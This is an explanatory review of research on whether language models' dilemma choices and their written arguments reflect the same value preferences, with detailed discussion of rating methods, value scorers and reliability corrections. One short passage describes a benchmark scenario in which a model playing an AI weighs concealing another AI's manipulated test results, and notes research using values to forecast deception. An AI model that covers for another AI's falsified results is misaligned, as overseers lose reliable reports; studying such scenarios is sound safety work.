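# Whether Language Models' Choices and Arguments Express the Same Values

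## The question and what would answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to report a colleague or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. To find out which considerations weigh most in those answers, researchers usually give a model a dilemma and record which of two actions it selects. The model can also write arguments about the dilemma. Its selections and arguments may not express the same values, so a record of the selections may not show what the arguments will favour.

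*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) is a collection of everyday dilemmas that lists the values behind each action. In one, Emma has a terminal illness and is wondering whether to announce it on social media, which may distress her friends and relatives. The collection lists honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love as the values behind telling people, and self, privacy and independence as those behind staying silent.

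Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, put such dilemmas to models with two separate prompts. One omits the lists of values and asks the model to answer only "Action 1" or "Action 2". The model might choose disclosure, for example. The other prompt asks for a fixed number of arguments (five, ten or twenty), starting with those for the action the model agrees with and ordered by its own value preferences. In the example Nair and Wang print, the arguments for disclosure come first, led by authenticity and the support of a community, and the emotional burden on others comes sixth.

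Here the choice and the arguments favour the same action, but that is little evidence that they express the same values. Compassion might have decided the choice, while the arguments rely mainly on authenticity, which is closer to honesty. The argument about the burden on friends also appeals to something very like compassion, which the dataset lists on the side of disclosure. To separate these possibilities, researchers need hundreds of dilemmas in which each value appears in different combinations with others.

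### Values, preferences and profiles

A value here is a general consideration, such as honesty or privacy, that can count for or against an action. A value preference is how strongly a model favours one value over others, as inferred from its outputs. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or experiences. In a dilemma choice, the model must pick one of two actions without explaining why. In argument generation, it writes reasons for or against an action.

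Researchers compute a value profile, a list with one number per value, from many outputs of the same kind. DailyDilemmas has 301 values, so Nair and Wang compute one list of 301 numbers from a model's choices and another from its arguments. A latent value profile is a single, unobserved list that supposedly produces the model's behaviour in both tasks.

Nair and Wang computed these profiles for base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Base models needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right form. The comparison is useful because the further training might instil one set of values across tasks, which should bring a model's two profiles closer together.

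The idea of a latent profile has a well-developed counterpart in the psychology of human beings. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten:

| Value | Its goal, in brief |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge |
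| Hedonism | pleasure |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
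| Universalism | tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, achievement conflicts with benevolence when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping someone else. He reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 values.

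Schwartz also holds that values are beliefs bound up with emotion, but we can ask whether a language model has a latent profile without assuming this is true of the model. The question depends only on whether the model's priorities keep the same order from one situation to the next.

### The datasets

DailyDilemmas contains 1,360 dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and named the values behind each action. MoralChoice, the dataset from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), also offers two actions per scenario. It has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life.

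*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system. In one, it must decide whether to conceal that another AI has manipulated test results, when revealing this would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. The paper sorts the values in the dilemmas into 16 classes, including privacy, truthfulness and care.

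*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Nair and Wang take only 63 open-ended questions from it, on subjects such as crime and automation, and these have no value labels.

In Value Portrait, by Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), the model sees a query from a chatbot log or an advice forum, along with one possible response, and rates how similar the response is to its "own thoughts". There are 520 such pairs. Human ratings link the pairs to Schwartz's ten values. About 46 people rated each pair and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. A pair counts as a measure of security, for example, if people who score high on security tend to rate it differently from people who score low.

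### Three hypotheses

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the assumption behind studies of this kind, that we can infer a model's values from its choices in dilemmas. At least three explanations of those choices are compatible with a tidy-looking profile.

The single-profile hypothesis holds that one latent value profile drives both choices and arguments, so the choice profile and the argument profile are two imperfect measurements of it. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work in this spirit as treating "LLMs as individuals". AIRiskDilemmas provides some support for this view. Chiu, Wang and colleagues saw little change in three models' rankings of values when they varied the amount of reasoning before an answer. But every ranking in that comparison came from choices, so it shows that a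 choice profile can be stable but not that arguments share it.

Under the task-profile hypothesis, a model has one stable set of preferences when it chooses and another when it argues. Chiu, Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern, though between two kinds of short answer. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more (stated preferences) and compared the resulting rankings with those implied by the models' choices in dilemmas (revealed preferences). Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly and first when choosing. Across all 16 values, the rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

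Yet each ranking was fairly consistent with itself. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the stated preferences scored 0.629 for GPT-4o and 0.550 for Claude across five wordings of the question, and the revealed preferences scored 0.692 and 0.762 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education. These scores should be compared with caution, because changing the wording and changing the context are different tests. The minus signs on the correlations should be ignored, because with only 16 values a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent significance level. The figures do make close agreement between the stated and revealed rankings unlikely.

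The format hypothesis, which is more deflationary, treats the measured profiles as mostly products of the prompt and of the answer format, meaning the kind of output the prompt requests (a rating, a forced choice, a list of arguments, a free answer). Scherrer, Shi and colleagues asked about each MoralChoice scenario in six forms, from three templates and two orders of the actions, and found that some models' answers changed with the wording even on the easy scenarios. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. With the plain instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. With an added instruction to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, the correlations between values came close to Schwartz's circle. One added line can therefore produce a coherent, human-looking set of values, so coherence within a single conversation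 is weak evidence that the profile belongs to the model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the wider literature, similarly cautions that results on moral tests do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

The hypotheses differ in what they predict:

| Hypothesis | Same task, new wording | Choice profile against argument profile | Changing whatever drives the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
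| Single profile | close agreement | agreement up to the limit set by measurement noise | arguments shift in the same direction |
| Task profiles | close agreement | little agreement, however good the measurements | arguments stay much as they were |
| Format | poor agreement | agreement that comes and goes with the prompts | no stable driver to change |

Moving from a forced choice to a list of arguments also changes the format, so a gap between the two profiles could reflect either task profiles or format effects. The column on rewording can be used to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options in their dilemmas and found about 92.5 percent of choices unchanged, which counts against an extreme version of the format hypothesis, although reversing the options is about the mildest change possible. Nair and Wang's main result, a weak agreement between choices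 and arguments, is compatible with task profiles, with format effects, and even with a single profile if the measurements are noisy enough. Different hypotheses could also hold for different values, as when a model has a general commitment to honesty but only local habits about ambition or tradition.

### Correlation, prediction and common cause

Nair and Wang conclude that value preferences "shape" both decisions and features of the arguments, but their evidence consists of correlations, which don't by themselves show causes. Research on people illustrates the gap. In 2002–3 more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey completed a values scale and said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition, as he had expected from the theory.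 It is a separate question, about prediction, whether the values scale would forecast a new respondent's answer better than, say, age and religion would. The survey leaves open the causal question of whether a person who came to care less about conformity would change their answer, because the same upbringing might have produced both the conformity and the attitude.

For language models, the correlation is computed across values. It measures whether the values with high numbers in the choice profile also tend to have high numbers in the argument profile. A correlation of 0.2 means that one profile accounts for 4 percent of the variation in the other (the square of 0.2). With 301 values, any correlation above roughly 0.11 would be statistically significant if the values were independent, but similar values such as honesty and truthfulness plainly are not. A correlation can therefore be statistically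 significant and still be almost useless for forecasting.

A test of prediction needs cases outside the data that produced the profile, and it needs a baseline. If most models rank honesty high in everything they write, as they may well do, a forecast that honesty will come early in a given model's arguments would often be right without any knowledge of that model's choices. A fair test therefore checks whether a model's own choice profile forecasts its arguments better than the average profile of other models does. Chiu, Wang and colleagues make a predictive claim when they propose values as an early warning of risky behaviour. They compare how often a behaviour such as deception occurs when a given value is associated with the action and when it is not, and they also report that values predict behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test. An early warning can work even if the values do not cause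 the behaviour.

Even a strong correlation between a model's choices and its arguments cannot establish that they have a common cause, meaning a single latent profile that produces both. Two separately learned habits would produce the same correlation if both came from training text in which people praise honesty. If the model writes its arguments after its choice in the same conversation, the arguments may simply justify that choice. Using separate prompts rules out this last explanation but does not distinguish a common cause from separate habits. Nor does a weak correlation rule out a common cause, because noisy measurements can hide the relationship.

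Changing a common cause changes both of its effects. To test whether choices and arguments have one, an experiment can alter whatever appears to drive the choices, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the arguments shift in the direction and by the amount that the hypothesis implies. The alteration has to be narrow. An instruction to put privacy first would probably change both choices and arguments, but it could do so by affecting two unconnected mechanisms. A stronger test would identify an internal state of the model from its choices alone, change that state, and check whether the model's arguments change too.

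### Short tests and long answers

The distinction matters in practice because models are often used differently from how their values are tested. Nair and Wang point out that evaluations typically use multiple-choice or other brief responses, while real applications often call for answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens (word fragments). Han and colleagues object that existing tests rely on psychological questionnaires or safety scenarios, which don't much resemble what people ask a chatbot.

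This question matters most directly for advice. Chen and colleagues presented 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums to three models and found that all of them favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. They worry that this preference, repeated over many conversations, could make the advice people receive more uniform. However, each model in their experiment returned only its chosen option, without an explanation. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to leave a small town will usually get several paragraphs that give considerations on both sides and put some of them first. If a single latent profile underlies both kinds of output, the same preference should appear in those paragraphs, and a developer can use a quick forced-choice test instead of reading them. If models have separate task profiles, a developer has to test the long answers themselves, because a model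 that passes the forced-choice test may still favour different values in the text its users read. If the format hypothesis is right, even the results of testing long answers would apply only to prompts similar to those tested.

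## How a value profile is computed from choices and from text

Researchers need a rule to turn hundreds of choices or lists of arguments into a value profile, and different rules can rank the values differently.

### Counting wins

The simplest rule is to count values. For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues treat the values behind the chosen action as selected and those behind the other action as neglected, then subtract the neglected total from the selected total. They normalise the results because some kinds of value occur much more often than others.

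Counting gives every value behind an action the same credit. Nair and Wang object that a language model may prefer some of those values to others. Suppose a model always takes the honest option, and honest options in the dataset usually require courage too. Counting then credits courage with nearly as many wins as honesty, although courage never affected the model's choices. Separating the two requires both dilemmas in which courage appears without honesty and a rule that accounts for which other values were present.

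Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only one value per option. They give a model the benefits and drawbacks of each option and prompt it to name the dominant core value in one to four words. Each choice is then between two values. The disadvantage is that this leaves out every other consideration. Emma's dilemma about announcing her illness might become a choice between honesty and privacy, with compassion left out.

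For AIRiskDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues keep several values per action and rate the values with Elo, a system from chess. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which applies the same procedure, describes a choice as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the rejected one. A value's rating rises more when it beats a highly rated value than when it beats one that usually loses. The final ratings rank the values from 1 to 16. Elo is built for two players and can't represent a team, so it treats each dilemma as a set of matches between pairs of values. If courage and honesty support the same action, courage gets credit for the win even when honesty decided the choice.

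### TrueSkill

Nair and Wang adapt a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed at Microsoft and described in *TrueSkill*. The original system rates individual players of online games from team results. Nair and Wang treat the values as players and the two actions as teams, and they count the action that the language model chooses as the winner.

For each value, TrueSkill keeps a Gaussian belief N(μ, σ²). This is a bell curve whose centre μ is the current estimate of the preference and whose width σ is the uncertainty about it. In any one dilemma, the pull of a value varies around the underlying preference with a fixed variance β². The strength of an action is the sum of the pulls of its values. The chance that the language model chooses action A over action B is therefore

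P(A over B) = Φ(t), with t = (sum of μ over A − sum of μ over B) / c

c² = sum of (σ² + β²) over all the values on both sides

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Once the language model has chosen, μ rises for each value behind the chosen action and falls for each value behind the other, by

(σ² / c) × φ(t) / Φ(t)

Here t is the lead that the chosen action had beforehand, and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is almost zero when the chosen action was the clear favourite, and it grows when the choice was a surprise. Because of the factor σ², well-established ratings move less. The uncertainty σ shrinks a little with each dilemma, and the updated beliefs are the starting point for the next one. After the last dilemma, the 301 ratings μ are the choice profile.

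Nair and Wang work through two dilemmas in which every value starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.333. The first, a disclosure dilemma shortened from Emma's, sets honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy and compassion against privacy and independence, and the language model chooses disclosure. The second sets compassion, empathy, sacrifice and consideration against honesty, courage and integrity, and the model chooses the honest action. The table compares some of the resulting estimates with a simple count.

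| Value | Wins minus losses | μ after disclosure dilemma | μ after both dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +2 | 25.013 | 29.465 |
| Integrity | +1 | 25.000 | 29.459 |
| Vulnerability | +1 | 25.013 | 25.013 |
| Privacy | −1 | 24.987 | 24.987 |
| Compassion | 0 | 25.013 | 20.561 |
| Sacrifice | −1 | 25.000 | 20.541 |

Honesty gains 0.013 from the disclosure dilemma and 4.452 from the other, more than 300 times as much. The difference comes from the number of values on each side. In the disclosure dilemma, five values at 25 add up to 125 and two add up to 50. With c at about 24.65, the lead t is about 3.04, so TrueSkill gives disclosure a 99.9 percent chance before the language model has answered anything. The choice only confirms this prediction, and the estimates hardly move. In the other dilemma, three values with a total of about 75 beat four with a total of about 100. The lead was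 about −1.01, which gave the honest action a chance of roughly 15 percent, and the surprise moves every value by about 4.45. (TrueSkill also allows for draws, which shifts t slightly. The printed figures follow from the standard setting β = σ/2 if a draw has a 10 percent chance, although a forced choice cannot end in a draw.)

The effect changes the order of the values. Simple counting ranks compassion (one win, one loss) above privacy (one loss), but TrueSkill rates compassion more than four points lower than privacy. Vulnerability and integrity have one win each, but only integrity's rating rises noticeably, because its side was outnumbered.

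The arithmetic therefore suggests that the estimates depend on how many values are attached to each action, which GPT-4, not human annotators, decided in DailyDilemmas. In the disclosure dilemma, choosing disclosure moves the ratings by 0.013, while choosing silence would have moved them by 9.5, raising privacy to about 34.5 and lowering honesty to about 15.5. The wording of the labels matters as well. In the full version of Emma's dilemma, six values support disclosure and three oppose it, and choosing disclosure raises honesty by about 0.03. If GPT-4 had written "care" in place of empathy, compassion and love, there would have been four values against three, and the same choice would have raised honesty by about 0.85.

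There is some justification for adding the values up, since an action with six considerations behind it may have a better case than an action with three. But empathy, compassion and love are hardly three separate considerations. Much of the problem also comes from the starting value of 25. If every value started at 0, extra values would add nothing to a side's expected strength, and the first choice would move each value by about 2.3 whichever action the language model picked. Later dilemmas partly correct the problem, because when the side with fewer values unexpectedly wins, more values fall than rise. It would take a test to show how complete the correction is after 1,360 dilemmas.

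The same weakness appears in rating systems for games. Herbrich and colleagues suspected that the additive assumption was the reason TrueSkill did worse than Elo at identifying evenly matched games between small teams. Nikolenko and Sirotkin (2011), in *A New Bayesian Rating System for Team Competitions*, argue that players on a small winning team get "a relatively unfair rating boost". They tested this on 680 tournaments of a problem-solving game. Using the average of the players instead of the sum gave better predictions in 237 of the last 300 tournaments and worse ones in 57, although the average did slightly worse over all 680. Values may not combine the way players' skills do, but recomputing the choice profiles with averages would be an easy check on Nair and Wang's results.

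Rare values are a further source of error. Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas and kept the values that appeared in at least 100 of them. At that rate, the rarest values would appear in only about three of the 1,360 dilemmas in the final dataset. TrueSkill gives such values a large σ, but Nair and Wang's profile uses only μ, so a value with three appearances counts as much in a correlation as one with hundreds. Their prompt may also introduce a bias, because it always labels acting "Action 1" and not acting "Action 2". A language model that tends to answer "Action 1" would therefore appear to prefer whichever values favour acting.

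### Utility models

Utility models apply similar mathematics to options instead of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented the two outcomes in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. Their model gives each outcome x a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and predicts

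P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

For example, if the means of two outcomes differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the outcome with the higher mean 84 percent of the time. A fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances so that the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. The σ in this formula describes variation in the language model's answers, unlike the σ in TrueSkill, which describes uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. Presenting each pair in both orders makes a language model that always answers "A" look indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time.

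The quality of the fit shows how coherent the choices are. If a language model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of numbers can reproduce all three preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fits the same kind of model to choices among 144 scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, and measures coherence by how often the fitted utilities match the observed preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a harder test, leaving 5 percent of the pairs out of the fitting and checking how well the utilities predict them. It also checks whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country gets a higher utility, and finds an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

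A utility model assigns utilities to outcomes, not to values, so it can show that a language model consistently prefers one outcome to another without showing which value explains the preference. To show that the preference is for privacy, for example, researchers would have to label the outcomes with values or compare outcomes that differ only in privacy.

### The order of arguments

Nair and Wang score the values in arguments by position, since their prompt asks for the preferred action and values first. GPT-4o splits each response into separate arguments and assigns each argument a set of values from the list of 301. For each value, Nair and Wang find the first argument that invokes it and divide that argument's position by the number of arguments. They average this fraction over all the responses that mention the value, then negate the average so that a higher number means an earlier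 appearance.

Suppose a language model writes three responses of ten arguments each. Honesty first appears in argument 1 of one response and argument 3 of another, and the third response never mentions it. Dividing by ten gives positions of 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, and the preference is the negative of that average, −0.2. Compassion first appears in arguments 6, 2 and 4, which gives an average of 0.4 and a preference of −0.4. Honesty ranks above compassion even though it appears in fewer responses, because the score depends only on how early a value appears in the responses that mention it. A value that appeared only once in the whole dataset, in an opening argument, would get −0.1, the best possible score.

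In responses from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, respect for privacy has an average position of 0.44. In a list of ten arguments, it would usually first appear around the fourth or fifth.

A value's position also depends on which action the language model favours. The arguments for that action come first, so values that count only against it come late, however much weight they have. A language model might give great weight to the distress of Emma's friends and still narrowly favour disclosure. Their distress would then come after all the arguments for disclosure. When the favoured action is also the one chosen in the forced choice, this ordering rule alone should produce some agreement between the two profiles.

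This profile also depends on the labels. Nair and Wang checked GPT-4o's labels on 200 arguments. About 94 percent of the values it assigned were relevant, but it found only about 73 percent of the relevant values on a reference list that GPT-5 proposed and one of the researchers filtered. A missed label can change a value's position a lot. If GPT-4o overlooks honesty in argument 1 and notices it in argument 4, the position changes from 0.1 to 0.4. Many of the 301 values also overlap. For example, an argument for confronting a friend who takes your food without asking receives four labels: respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. All four get the same position from that argument, so together they provide much less evidence than four independent observations would.

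### Value scorers for free text

Language models do not ordinarily rank their arguments by importance, so researchers need a way to find values in any text. A value scorer is a model that reads a text and labels the values it expresses or supports. Older methods count words from a fixed dictionary. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. A dictionary method can count the word "money" as a sign that the writer values power, even when the writer only describes picking some up. It can also miss achievement in a pupil's pleasure at a teacher's praise, because the text contains no word from the achievement list.

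Scorers built on language models can take context into account. Some detect only whether a value is present. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier of this kind based on DeBERTa, a language model often used to label text. The classifier was trained on arguments, each labelled by three crowdworkers, and estimates which of 19 values a new text contains.

A text can be about a value without supporting it. The sentence "Honesty is overrated, and a kind lie would spare her friends" is about honesty, so an accurate presence classifier should give honesty a high score. In a value profile, that score would look the same as one from a text that praised honesty, so Chetvergov and colleagues do not average presence scores with scores that record support or opposition.

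The method of Ye and colleagues, Generative Psychometrics for Values, does record the direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo first divides a text into short, self-contained statements such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, which Ye and colleagues trained from Llama 3 8B, estimates the probability that each statement is relevant to a given value. If that probability is above 0.5, and the statement is not neutral, its score is

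P(the statement supports the value) − P(the statement opposes the value)

The text's score for the value is the average of its statements' scores. The sentence about the kind lie might have a 5 percent probability of supporting honesty and an 85 percent probability of opposing it, which gives −0.80. If another sentence praised Emma's candour and scored +0.60, the average would be −0.10. The average excludes neutral and irrelevant statements, so a text whose only remarks about honesty are neutral has no score for honesty, rather than a score of zero.

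On 200 test items, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90.0 percent of cases and direction in 91.5 percent, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. The direction result is a little less impressive than it looks, because 146 of the items supported the value, so always answering "supports" would have been right 73 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues also compared their method with a dictionary on 791 blogs written by people. The two methods' scores for the same broad group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues count this in their method's favour because the correlations are at least positive, and they point to passages that the dictionary misreads. But correlations this weak do little to confirm that either method measures a writer's values.

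FULCRA, another scorer that Chetvergov and colleagues use, also distinguishes support from opposition, but it predicts a profile of Schwartz's values from the response as a whole. People working with a GPT model labelled its training data, and three annotators with training in psychology handled the uncertain cases. FULCRA scores nearly every response on several values, whereas ValueLlama gives almost half of them no score. The scorers' results for individual texts often conflict.

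### Reliability and attenuation

All these methods produce noisy profiles. If a language model writes its arguments about the same dilemmas twice, the two argument profiles will differ. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and we can express it as the correlation between them. Nair and Wang had models write ten sets of responses at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that lets the output vary randomly. The average correlation between the resulting profiles was 0.36 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and 0.48 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Noise of this size also lowers a profile's correlation with any other profile.

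Psychologists call this effect attenuation and have a standard correction for it. Suppose each number in a profile is the sum of a true preference and a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true preferences and to the errors in the other profile. The errors then make each profile more spread out, but do not make the two profiles vary together. Reliability is the share of a profile's variance that comes from the true preferences, and it follows that

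observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If an argument profile has a reliability of 0.36 and we assume a reliability of 0.80 for the choice profile, two profiles with identical true preferences would show a correlation of about 0.54 (the square root of 0.36 × 0.80) instead of 1. An observed correlation of 0.20, in the range of the weak correlations Nair and Wang report, would then imply a true correlation of about 0.37. For 0.20 to be compatible with identical preferences, the reliability of the choices would have to be as low as 0.11.

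The correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. Repeating the same prompts measures only random variation in the language model's output. The dilemmas, their wording and the value labels stay the same, so any errors they cause are counted as true preference. At a temperature of zero, a language model would normally repeat its choices exactly and appear perfectly reliable, even if half of those choices depended on the wording. It would be better to divide the dilemmas into two halves, compute a profile from each and correlate the two profiles. This correlation would probably be lower than the reliability estimated from repeated prompts, which would make the correction larger. When reliabilities are low, small errors in them have a large effect on the corrected figure, which can exceed 1.

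Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging several sets of responses. If one set has reliability r, the average of n sets has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Averaging ten sets with a reliability of 0.36 would give a profile with a reliability of about 0.85. Random variation in the arguments could then explain very little of a gap between arguments and choices. Averaging would not remove mistakes GPT-4o consistently makes in labeling certain kinds of argument, so human readers would still have to check a sample of the labels.

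## Do dilemma choices match the order of arguments?

In the most direct test of the single-profile hypothesis, Nair and Wang computed a choice profile and an argument profile for each of ten models and found that the two correlated only weakly. The highest correlation they report for models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) is 0.24. For four larger models, which they added later, the correlations range from 0.26 to 0.38.

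The study's first version, a June 2025 preprint, covered only the smaller models. Nair and Wang added the larger models, two checks on their method and a worked example in which a model's choice does not match its arguments for the version in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

### The models and the main result

Nair and Wang tested ten models, two from each of five families: Llama 3 8B (Meta), Gemma 2 9B (Google), Mistral 7B (Mistral AI), Qwen2 7B (Alibaba) and OLMo 7B (Allen Institute for AI). The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each family was tested before and after instruction tuning, which Nair and Wang call alignment.

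The developers did this training in different ways. Llama 3, Qwen2 and OLMo learned from pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, a method called direct preference optimisation. Google trained Gemma 2 with a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences, and merged several versions of the trained model. Mistral 7B learned only from examples of instructions and good answers. The charts label the earlier OLMo version "sft" (supervised fine-tuning), so it had apparently learned from such examples too. OLMo therefore does not offer a true comparison with a base model.

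For lists of ten arguments, Nair and Wang mark four of the ten correlations as statistically significant. Judging by the figures they print, these are probably the correlations for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and for the base version of Qwen2. Lists of five arguments also gave four significant correlations, and lists of twenty gave two.

The table shows the printed figures for ten arguments, including those for the larger models. The last two columns show how similar a model's argument profile stays when the model writes the arguments again.

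| Model | Choices and arguments, base | Choices and arguments, instruction-tuned | Repeated arguments, base | Repeated arguments, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | not significant | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
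| Qwen2 72B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The ranges come from a check on the worked examples in the prompts. Nair and Wang tried three sets of examples and found that the results hardly changed. But for the correlation between choices and arguments, the check covers only instruction-tuned models, which don't normally need examples. It excludes the base models, which do need them, because their results were not significant. The examples could still have affected the base models' correlations.

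These correlations are weak. Suppose we pick two values at random and use the choice profile to guess which ranks higher in the arguments. If the numbers in both profiles follow bell curves, the guess will be right about 57 percent of the time for Gemma 2 9B and 62 percent for Qwen2 72B, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A developer therefore can't rely on a forced-choice test to predict which values a model will put first in its arguments.

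### Instruction tuning and model size

In all the families with printed figures, the instruction-tuned version has the higher correlation. Nair and Wang conclude that alignment makes models modestly more consistent. The evidence for this is thin, because with 301 values the difference between two such correlations would typically vary by about 0.08 by chance. Only Llama 3 8B's gain, 0.22, is clearly larger than that. The other gains are 0.03 (Qwen2 7B), 0.04 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.09 (Qwen2 72B).

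Instruction tuning also makes most models' arguments more repeatable, which raises their correlation with the choices even if the underlying preferences are no closer together. In Llama 3 70B, tuning raised the agreement between repeated argument profiles (their reliability) from 0.15 to 0.48, but the correlation with the choices only from 0.26 to 0.30. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for noise in the arguments and gives about 0.67 before tuning and 0.43 after. The first figure is uncertain, because small errors in a reliability as low as 0.15 change the result a lot. Still, the corrected correlation falls in Llama 3 70B and barely changes in Qwen2 72B (0.56 before, 0.61 after). The results therefore provide little support for the idea that instruction tuning instils one set of values across both tasks.

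Nair and Wang suggest explanations for the two weakest results. They think Mistral 7B is inconsistent because it learned only from example answers, and they attribute OLMo's weak correlation to its particular training procedure. (In the preprint they had blamed "suboptimal convergence or lower-quality training data".) The five families differ in their data, developers and training methods, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters. OLMo's arguments also varied widely between samples, which would by itself produce a weak correlation with anything else.

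The published paper contradicts itself about how model size affects the correlations. A footnote reports "lower correlation values" for the Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B families and treats this as a sign that inconsistency persists at larger scales, but an appendix describes the larger models' correlations as better but still weak. The figures agree with the appendix. In each of the four possible comparisons, the larger model's correlation is higher by 0.16 to 0.36.

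Less noisy arguments do not fully explain this increase. The arguments of the base version of Llama 3 70B are no more repeatable than those of base Llama 3 8B (0.15 against 0.22), yet they correlate better with the model's choices (0.26 against −0.10). Larger models may have more unified preferences, or they may be better at the tasks. A small base model that only partly understands a dilemma will make some choices more or less arbitrarily, and it may ignore the instruction to put its preferred values first. The trend is suggestive at best, because the data cover only two model families, with a single size above ten billion parameters in each.

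### Longer lists and other subjects

If arguments express a stable set of preferences, the number of arguments should make little difference to a model's profile. Nair and Wang found that the profiles from ten and twenty arguments agreed with each other better than either did with the profile from five. In their abstract, they call the agreement between different list lengths "similarly weak" to the agreement between choices and arguments, which seems too pessimistic for DailyDilemmas. They give no figures for individual models, but the scale of their chart comparing list lengths runs up to 0.8, while the highest mark on their chart comparing choices with arguments is 0.2. Some pairs of argument profiles therefore probably agree fairly well.

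The weaker results for five arguments may come partly from the scoring, which ignores responses that don't mention a value. A minor consideration gets a poor score when it appears late in a long list, but a list of five often omits it, so its score doesn't suffer. Short lists therefore hide much of the difference between values that a model always puts first and values that it mentions early only when they are central to the dilemma.

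OpinionQA has no value labels, so Nair and Wang could not compute choice profiles from it and used it only to compare arguments with each other. Agreement between repeated samples was lower than on DailyDilemmas (roughly 0.3 at best, compared with about 0.5, judging by the charts). Agreement between list lengths was generally lower too, and instruction tuning improved it in only some comparisons. Nair and Wang infer that models are more consistent about everyday moral problems than about wider social issues such as crime and technology.

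The number of questions could explain much of this difference. An appendix refers to "all 300" samples from DailyDilemmas, which suggests that the models wrote arguments for only 300 of the 1,360 dilemmas. GPT-4o was told to pick five values for each argument, so 300 lists of ten arguments would give about 50 labels per value. The 63 questions from OpinionQA would give about ten. Profiles with so few labels are noisier, so they would agree less even if the models were equally consistent on both datasets' topics. Nair and Wang could check this by recomputing the DailyDilemmas profiles from 63 randomly chosen dilemmas.

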